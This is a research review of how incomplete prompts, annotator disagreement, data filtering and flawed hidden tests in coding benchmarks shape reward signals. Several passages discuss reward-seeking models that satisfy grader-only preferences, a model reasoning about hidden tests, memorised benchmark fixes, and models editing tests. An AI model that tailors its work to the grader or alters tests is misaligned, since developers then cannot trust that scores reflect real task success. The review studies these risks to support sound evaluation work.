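| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
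| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

The middle condition is the most informative about grading, because only the graders had the added context. Model graders reversed their preference in two of the three comparisons and broke a near-tie in the third. Human graders did not change their favorite in any comparison. They reversed their preference in two comparisons only when the responding models also had the context, and that result partly depends on how well each model used it.

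Part of the effect may come from graders using the context as a checklist, rather than from the information itself. Model graders were instructed to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that satisfied more of them. People also had to mark whether each response met each requirement before they chose. Agreement was highest, between 77% and 83%, on pairs where one response satisfied more of the requirements than the other.

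The same problem affects the finding on style. Malaviya and colleagues collected written reasons for the verdicts, and GPT-4o sorted them by whether they concerned content or surface features such as tone, length and formatting. When graders had context, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. But the instructions also told the model graders to explain which parts of the context the better response had used, and that alone would reduce remarks about style. The experiment is stronger evidence that incomplete prompts leave verdicts unsettled than that graders judge by style when context is missing.

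### How models and annotators fill the gaps

Annotators who produce ordinary preference data don't get a description of the user. Herlihy and colleagues argue that these annotators can't reliably infer what the user wanted, so training teaches the model the annotators' preferences instead. They add that annotators usually judge a single response, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. A question helps only after the user answers it, whereas a long or mistaken answer can look helpful right away. Missing information is also one reason annotators disagree.

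The behavior of deployed chatbots fits this account but doesn't prove it. In the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, assistants asked for or offered clarification in about 2% of their turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%. A long answer that covers several readings of a request can score acceptably when the grader's reading is unknown, and a model could learn to write such answers without representing the grader at all.

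Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers, which guess at the missing information, would suit different kinds of user. Gemini gave higher ratings for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings of a small sample correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income. If graders have in mind the same typical user that the model's default answers suit, a helpful model will often satisfy them anyway, which leaves a reward-seeking model little to gain.

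### From chat logs to training prompts

Nearly all of these labels came from models, and models don't agree closely on what is unclear. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mark WildChat conversations in which the user made an ambiguous request. The two models agreed on 81% of conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. If both used the label equally often, these figures imply that each applied it to about 27% of conversations, although 73% would also fit. Kappa was only 0.20 for whether the chatbot had made an assumption without stating it. GPT-4o, which labeled the prompts for three of the studies above, is much older than either model.

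Human judgment doesn't provide a firm standard either. Jiang and colleagues had three people look at each of 100 prompts from their open-ended set. For 89 of them, a majority agreed that the prompt was open-ended, but estimates of how many reasonable answers a prompt allowed varied widely. For one prompt, the three responses were "fewer than 3", "10 to 20" and "more than 20". The check covered only prompts that GPT-4o had labelled open-ended, so it can't be used to estimate how many open-ended prompts GPT-4o missed.

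Prompts from benchmarks and public logs are also a stand-in for the ones developers train on. Visitors to Chatbot Arena come to test models, which Potts and Sudhof say leads to very different interactions from ordinary use. WildChat reflects how people used ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Jiang and colleagues also excluded prompts of more than 200 characters, and long prompts often contain the code or text the user wants help with. Their figures and those of Kirsten and colleagues describe short requests, so they probably overstate how much information is missing from chat prompts in general.

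A prompt can also look incomplete because the researchers removed it from its conversation. "Make it shorter" is clear to a chatbot that has just written an essay. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that 10 of 171 security and privacy prompts from 100 WildChat conversations, or about 6%, depended on earlier context. The share could be higher for writing and coding, where users often revise a draft over several turns. Chatbots may also remember facts about the user from previous conversations, and none of the labels reflect this.

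This missing history matters for training if the developer trains on isolated messages. The model then has no essay to shorten, and a request that was clear in the original chat becomes underspecified. If the training prompt includes the whole conversation, a label based on the last message alone overstates the ambiguity.

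## How often annotators agree in preference datasets

Many open preference datasets take their prompts from the same kind of chat logs and have several annotators judge each pair of answers. When annotators disagree, the prompt may be ambiguous or an annotator may have made a mistake, so agreement rates measure ambiguity only indirectly. They also depend heavily on how researchers collected and filtered the judgments.

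NVIDIA describes three such datasets in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues recalculated agreement with the disputed pairs included for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. All these papers use a form of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-point scale a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

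| Dataset | People per item | What they judged | Weighted kappa before filtering | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Which answer is better, slightly or significantly, with ties allowed | 0.268 | – |
| HelpSteer2, compared answers | 3–5 | Difference between two helpfulness scores | 0.389 | – |
| HelpSteer2, single answers | 3–5 | Helpfulness on a five-point scale | 0.465 | 0.791 |
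| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3–5 | Which answer is better, from −3 to +3, with no ties | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5 | Which answer is better, from −3 to +3, with no ties | – | 0.890 |

These figures are not directly comparable. The helpfulness scores for single answers measure something different from a choice between two answers. The difference between two scores includes the errors in both, which is one reason kappa is lower for compared answers than for single ones. The last column covers only the judgments that remained after filtering.

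Weighted kappa also doesn't measure how often two people choose the same answer. Votes of +1 and +3 favor the same answer, but the formula penalizes them at least as heavily as votes of −1 and +1, which favor different ones. If annotators use the scale in the same way, subtracting weighted kappa from 1 gives the share of variance in these graded votes that comes from disagreement. That share is 73% for MultiPref and 61% for the compared answers in HelpSteer2.

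### How filtering raises agreement

Removing votes and pairs accounts for the entire rise in kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues first kept the three closest votes out of as many as five on each pair. They then dropped the 10% of pairs where these three votes were more than two points apart. These two steps raised kappa to 0.843. Finally, they removed the 22% of pairs whose average vote rounded to zero, because they considered the preference too uncertain to train on.

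Keeping only the votes closest to each other raises agreement even when the votes contain no information. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always choose the same one, and keeping those three gives perfect agreement. With six options and fewer voters, this selection still raises agreement, but by less.

The two-point limit also means that votes for different answers remain in the data only if both preferences are slight. The scale has no zero, so these votes are at least two points apart, at −1 and +1, and a stronger preference on either side would exceed the limit.

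HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same limit, which explains why *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found perfect agreement in part of the dataset. The paper held out one annotator's vote and tested whether the others' votes predicted it, using only cases where the others agreed on the better answer. The held-out vote favored the same answer in 96% of cases when the others' average preference was slight, and in all 3,929 cases when it was stronger. If one annotator votes +2, a vote for the other answer is at least three points away, so the limit would exclude the pair.

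In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues report discarding about half of all annotations, including those from people who often disagreed with others. Agreement also rose partly because the instructions became clearer, for example about how to judge helpfulness when a prompt was unclear. A rule like this makes annotators agree and gives the grader a consistent reading of the prompt, but it adds no information about what the user wanted.

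Instructions can also lead annotators to prefer the same things. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators judging code had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established coding styles. Agreement was highest on the code subset, at 0.897, but a user who asked for a working program may not care about comments.

Annotators share some preferences without being told to. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators compared pairs of answers and also rated each answer's helpfulness separately. On 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, they still consistently preferred one answer. Some of these preferences may reflect differences in quality too small to show on a five-point scale, but others are probably shared taste.

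### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied the votes that filters like these remove. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of the 10,000 pairs were divided, as were 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each answer separately, so the researchers treated a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

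To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and developed their list of ten causes. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Each answer follows a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | One answer is much longer than the other | 38% | 44% |
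| Format | A comparison of two hot pot styles uses a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans imitate the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | One explanation of Schrödinger's cat is more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One answer rejects physical punishment of pets and the other suggests methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One answer says a garbled sum can't be evaluated and the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
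| Complying or refusing | Only one answer helps design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Both answers reject a prejudiced question, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer contains a mistake that some annotators missed or excused | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset, so many pairs had at least two causes of disagreement. Verbosity was the most common cause in both. Disagreements over safety and two kinds of refusal appeared only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests.

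Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes. Multiplying each cause's frequency among divided pairs by the share of pairs that were divided gives its frequency among all pairs. Verbosity contributed to disagreement on about 15% of all pairs in MultiPref and 11% in HelpSteer2, while errors contributed to disagreement on about 5% and 6%, respectively.

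However, the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, without asking the annotators. Almost any two answers differ somewhat in length or format, so a researcher can find a plausible difference in style even when the votes split for another reason, such as carelessness. The samples were also small. With 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

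### Why divided pairs are not a count of unclear prompts

Underspecification contributed to 20% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. As a share of all pairs, this is

MultiPref: 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.078, or about 8%

HelpSteer2: 0.24 × 0.22 = 0.053, or about 5%

The share of unclear prompts is probably higher, because Zhang and colleagues used this label only when the two answers followed different valid readings of the prompt. If both answers follow the same reading, annotators have no reason to disagree about it, and the prompt looks clear. Even when the readings differ, every annotator may favor the same one.

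A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an unclear prompt has two equally plausible readings, and each of the two answers and four annotators independently follows one of them. The answers will follow different readings half the time, and when they do, the annotators will disagree 7/8 of the time, so only 44% of unclear prompts would produce a divided pair. The 8% in MultiPref would then imply that about 18% of prompts are unclear. If the answers and annotators instead followed the more natural reading 80% of the time, only 19% of unclear prompts would produce a divided pair, and the implied share would be about 41%.

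The first result happens to match the 18% of chat prompts that Malaviya and colleagues found to be incomplete, but the assumptions behind it are invented. Two models are likely to choose the same reading more often than if they chose independently. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that language models' default answers tend to be alike, which makes it harder to learn what different people prefer. The researchers therefore generated sets of deliberately different answers for the Community Alignment dataset. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it much easier to tell an even split from a single dissenter than with three or four votes.

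The hidden cases matter less for RL than you would expect from their number. If all of a model's answers to an unclear prompt follow the same reading, the choice of reading doesn't affect their relative rewards. It matters once some answers follow a second reading and the grader scores them differently.

### How a split vote becomes a fixed preference

Training a reward model on the majority's choice for each pair exaggerates small differences in taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two correct answers. If five people vote on each pair, the longer answer wins the majority 68% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 and a 68% preference to a gap of 0.77, so taking the majority nearly doubles the reward for length.

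The reward model then always gives a higher score to the longer of two otherwise equal answers, although a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the shorter one on 40% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn which pairs annotators disagree on. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once on every individual vote, and tested them on at least 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to the response it favored. A probability near 0.5 means the model barely favored that response, and one near 1 means it favored it strongly.

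| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed: nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Tied: most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly divided: each answer had a significant preference | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

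On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was about as confident on divided pairs (0.798 on average) as on agreed ones (0.786). At most three of the four votes on a divided pair (75%) can be on one side, so the model's average confidence on these pairs was higher than the largest possible majority. Training on every vote lowered confidence on all types of pair, but the model still didn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

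The result was weaker for HelpSteer2, where the model trained on majority labels was slightly less confident about divided pairs (0.722) than about agreed ones (0.751). The reward models were also small by current standards, and the MultiPref comparison included only 127 agreed and 178 divided pairs.

A second test gave similar results for both datasets. If a reward model's scores reflected disagreement among annotators, the gap between its scores for the two responses should be smaller for divided pairs. The researchers compared one divided pair with one other pair and guessed that the pair with the smaller gap was the divided one. With models trained on majority labels, this guess was right 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% by chance.

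The votes do contain some information about which pairs will divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both an average score for each answer and how much people's scores would vary. It identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and was about as accurate as ordinary reward models at predicting preferences. A developer could use such a model to remove contested pairs or treat them differently, which isn't possible with the single score an ordinary model produces.

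Language models that act as judges show the same pattern. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. On a set of underspecified prompts, judges gave answers that covered several readings an average score of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for answers that asked for clarification. On another benchmark, WildBench, responses that asked clarifying questions lost five of six comparisons. Six comparisons is a tiny sample, but if a grader used in training has this preference, it will consistently reward guessing over asking.

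Asking people to choose between answers can also produce a winner when they would accept either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. Most of the prompts concerned contested values or local customs. One example is about the year of independence, which could be 1957, for Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority.

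That percentage may reflect how readily people accepted answers more than it reflects distinct groups with different views. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted each one at random at that rate, about 81% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The 41% of prompts with no single most accepted answer matter more for reward models, because choosing one winner for these prompts requires an arbitrary tie-break, and a reward model trained on the result would learn it as a real preference.

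### When annotators disagree with themselves

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to taste, but people with settled tastes should give the same verdict when asked twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations don't reflect a real preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed one on the spot that depended on the question's wording.

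The researchers tested this on two existing datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a text-comparison model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of the pairs they rated, so relatively consistent annotators must have contributed many of the pairs. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

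Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so the researchers looked more closely at both datasets. The 673 PluriHarms comparisons came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

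In PRISM, some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the person's scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the person having no real preference, 14 to a preference formed on the spot, 4 to misreading or confusion, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled opinion. One annotator saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

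The 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers deliberately selected inconsistent cases. The causes they give are also their interpretations, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. A change in score doesn't always mean a change in preference, since someone who is stricter one day may score both answers lower and still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices between two answers are probably stable, especially when one is clearly better.

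Carelessness could also explain some of the inconsistency. However, the researchers found that annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and that inconsistency varied with the wording and type of content. They also found that an annotator's background and personality were poor predictors of inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent people in advance.

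Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was therefore not random, so more annotations would not average it out. Part of the difference could be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But a developer who filters annotators by consistency would still end up with a stricter grader.

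None of these studies measured how often annotators reverse a choice between the same two answers. Without that figure, we can't separate stable taste from inconsistency in MultiPref or HelpSteer2. Both explanations may be partly right, since a person can have a weak preference for short answers that other impressions sometimes outweigh.

Stable disagreement between annotators and inconsistency in their individual judgments can produce the same votes when each person votes once, so it makes little difference to the reward model which explanation is correct. Inconsistency removes a preference from the reward only if people's errors favor both sides equally. Otherwise, the reward model can learn a stable preference that no individual annotator holds.

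### What curation does to disagreement

Developers can also reduce disagreement by checking and correcting labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this on an unusually large scale for the company Skywork AI, starting with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People verified the labels for a small part of the data, following detailed instructions and checking facts with search engines and language models. The researchers then used the verified labels to guide language models and reward models, which curated the rest. They kept 26 million pairs.

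To compare methods of annotation, they labeled the verified pairs again in four ways and measured how often the result matched the verified label.

| Method | Objective preferences | Subjective preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples added | 93% | 84% |

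People without these tools matched the verified label on 81% of objective pairs, only five percentage points more than on subjective ones. If disagreement were mainly about taste, the difference should be larger. This suggests that much disagreement comes from error rather than taste, and that many ordinary labels are wrong because the annotator couldn't check a fact or a piece of code.

The public data also contained many labels that people disagreed with when they checked them. Liu and colleagues used two reward models to find suspect labels, then reversed them. In a random sample, people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels and 86% of the labels that were kept. When two older reward models were used instead, people agreed with only 60% of the reversals.

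Correcting labels improved the reward models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely changed the average score on reward-model benchmarks. After eight rounds of curation, a reward model trained on the original labels scored 72.2, one trained on filtered labels scored 79.0, and one that also used the reversed labels scored 83.0.

The instructions to annotators also mattered. The initial reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised that score by 0.4 points. Labels from people who also saw a description of the qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for that prompt, raised it by 1.1 points. The full procedure, with external tools, raised it by 3.2. So most of the improvement came from helping annotators check the answers, and a smaller part from telling them what to look for.

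These gains don't show that curation removes personal taste from the labels. Language models wrote the first version of the descriptions and guidelines, and annotators had to follow them even where their own preferences differed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. They also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those on which an annotator couldn't decide. In their view, the benchmarks consist largely of pairs with a clear winner, so a high score is weak evidence of how the reward model treats contested pairs.

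They report an early observation that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up superficial patterns, such as text format. They did not study this further, but it suggests that leaving disagreement in the data can also produce a fixed preference. A detailed guideline avoids that problem by giving every annotator the same standard. But if the guideline requires something the user's prompt doesn't imply, it adds a grader-only preference, which a model can learn more easily than the changing tastes of individual annotators.

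## Audits of coding and computer-use tasks

In many coding tasks, hidden tests, rather than annotators, grade the answers. Unlike an annotator's taste, a test's requirements are written in its code, so an auditor can compare them with the prompt and see exactly what the prompt leaves out. Audits of three coding benchmarks found flaws in roughly 16% to 34% of tasks. Some of these flaws reward answers that match a grader's taste, while others let wrong answers pass or make a task impossible.

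### How a GitHub issue becomes a coding task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts with an issue, a post that reports a bug or requests a feature. A developer later submitted a change to the code, called a pull request, that resolved the issue and added tests for the new behavior.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark turns this history into a task. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the tests or the discussion of the pull request. After the model edits the code, the grader runs two sets of tests, and the edited code must pass both. The first set failed before the developer's fix and passed afterward, so it checks whether the model has resolved the issue. The second set passed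 both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model has broken anything else.

Most of the problems come from the first set of tests, which developers write to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion about how it should work. These tests can depend on names, messages and design choices that a different correct fix wouldn't share.

One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a text-processing tool ignores its "copy" option, and the user asks whether they are missing something. A programmer could reasonably make the option work or document that it has no effect, but either solution would fail the hidden test. The test requires a warning that the option is deprecated, meaning it will be removed in a later version, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. OpenAI considers the task nearly impossible for a model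 that sees only the issue.

### The 2024 review of 1,699 tasks

OpenAI recruited 93 experienced Python developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks for vague issues and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each task on both problems from 0 to 3, with 2 and 3 counting as severe. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so one developer's severe rating was enough to flag a task.

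The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons and chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI acknowledges that this filter was probably too aggressive. On average, each developer flagged between 13% and 38% of tasks for an unclear description and between 20% and 61% for unfair tests. The low figures assume that no two developers flagged the same task for the same reason, and the high figures assume that they always agreed.

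Unclear descriptions and unfair tests often occur together. Their shares add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3% of tasks, so at least 31% of tasks had both problems. This means at least four fifths of the tasks with unclear descriptions also had unfair tests. However, at least 23% of tasks had unfair tests even though no developer considered the description severely unclear. Labeling prompts without looking at the grader, as the studies of chat prompts did, would miss these tasks.

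With the best publicly available agent software, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which excludes the flagged tasks. Part of the increase comes from the new benchmark's larger share of easy tasks. But success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as you would expect if many of the removed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

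### What the hardest remaining tasks required

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

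| Problem | Share of audited tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

An example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of how other programs are organized. A user asked for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. If that function doesn't exist, Python stops with an error before it runs any test in the file. A solution that draws the diagrams as the user asked will therefore fail unless it happens to contain a function with this name.

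One example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A pull request fixed three separate problems with a function that solves a type of equation. The task description mentions only one, that the function sometimes omits zero from its list of solutions, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

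The Pylint and SymPy tests both check for requirements that their prompts don't include. If correctness means meeting the requirements that a prompt states or plainly implies, both tests reject correct solutions. The two extra fixes in SymPy are still useful improvements, whereas the missing function name makes no difference to the Pylint user.

### Meeting an unstated requirement from memory

Models sometimes pass these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that isn't explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name in version 4.1 or 4.2. It included the parameter and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

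Django's code and release notes are public, so they were probably in the models' training data. OpenAI also tested for memorization more directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. Gemini produced both the description and the code change for another Django task when given only its identification number. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on tasks they saw in training because they know details that the underspecified tests require.

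The Django case shows that a model can be far more likely to meet an unstated requirement than it would be by chance. Reward-seekers aren't the only models that could benefit from this. A helpful model with the same memory might add the parameter because Django's developers had decided it was useful, and it would then pass the test too. GPT-5.2's remark about hidden tests suggests that it was thinking about the grader, but one sentence of reasoning can't establish why it included the parameter.

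### Why estimates for the same benchmark differ

The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't select. Tasks that o3 solved consistently are less likely to have a test that rejects most correct solutions, but o3 could have passed such a test every time if it remembered an unstated requirement.

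In an earlier review for the research group Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated a lower share of flawed tasks, between 5% and 10%. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying this 35% rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%.

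Brand and Denain deliberately used a strict standard. They counted one task as invalid because the issue described a failure with negative hours but the tests also covered negative minutes, which many programmers would have thought to fix too. They say relying more on each project's conventions could bring the estimate closer to 5%.

Most of the gap between 10% and 16% comes from how often the auditors found a flaw. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks had been flawed, they would have made up just under 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each task, which gave it more chances to notice a problem. Task difficulty doesn't explain the gap. All five systems had failed Brand and Denain's tasks, so those tasks should, if anything, have contained more flaws. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it still gives the earlier estimate.

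According to the page, Epoch AI also reduces one kind of mismatch by telling models in the prompt not to modify the tests, because the project's own tests will determine the grade. Without this warning, a model might rename a method throughout the project and update the tests to match. The code would work, but it would fail the grader's copy of the tests, which would still use the old name.

### What a repository can settle

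In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks built by a similar method. That July, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the prompts, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed.

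In the first review, AI agents based on OpenAI's Codex investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the project's code, run the tests and study failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

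The reviewers found four main problems:

- The tests are too strict and require implementation details that the prompt doesn't mention.
- The prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer.
- The prompt is misleading and points to behavior that the tests reject.
- The tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

OpenAI previously called the first two categories narrow tests and wide tests. Describing a wide test as an underspecified prompt shifts the blame from the test to the prompt, though a developer could fix the mismatch by either deleting the extra test or adding a sentence to the prompt.

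Tests that check too little may pass code that a project's maintainers would reject, but they don't reward a hidden preference. They also account for most of the difference between the two reviews. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Subtracting these tasks leaves about 25% and 23%, which is a better estimate of how often SWE-Bench Pro penalizes a reasonable answer. The subtraction is approximate because a task can have several problems.

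Some of even these tasks can be solved. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, so the model that achieved it must have solved at least some of them, about 4% or 5% of the whole benchmark.

The agents had access to all the files in the project's repository so that they could separate ordinary ambiguity from true underspecification. OpenAI considers an ambiguity reasonable if a model could resolve it by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. The same test separates inferable preferences from grader-only ones.

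The same test can require some details that a programmer could infer from the existing code and others that they could not. In the Pylint task, a programmer could infer that function names use lowercase words joined by underscores, but not that this part of the work needed its own function or that the function had to be called `get_annotation`.

### How repairs change the scores

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward depends on flawed tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 by repairing the tasks and running the agents again. Counting the flawed tasks would not have shown this. The benchmark has 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands into a computer. People and language models had reviewed the tasks extensively before release.

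The researchers used AI agents to collect bug reports, study previous attempts and propose repairs, which the benchmark's maintainers approved or rejected. This led to repairs of 28 tasks. In 57% of these, or 18% of the whole benchmark, the instructions didn't match the tests. Changes to software or websites had stopped 43% from working properly, and 29% had problems with the computing environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one problem.

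One task was to optimize a database query. Its tests required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions omitted this requirement. The repair kept the test and added the requirement to the instructions.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original and repaired versions. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates among the repaired tasks. In each, at most 15% of attempts passed before the repair and more than 50% passed afterward. The agents had often produced valid solutions that the old tests rejected.

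These pass rates allow a rough estimate of the taste share. Suppose the repaired tests measure correctness exactly, and half of the attempts at a task are correct. If 15% of attempts passed the old tests, only 30% of the correct ones did. The formula from the function-name example then gives

taste share = (1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 82%

The share would be higher if fewer attempts had passed before the repair or more had passed after it. But this estimate combines agents with very different abilities, while the taste share for training is about repeated attempts by one model. A repair may also have changed how the agents approached the task.

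Tasks like these would affect training, because unstated requirements have the most influence when models meet them occasionally. With a 15% pass rate, a group of eight attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, and the algorithm would then reinforce whatever distinguished that attempt from the others. If a test rejects all eight attempts, their rewards are equal, so the algorithm has no difference to reinforce.

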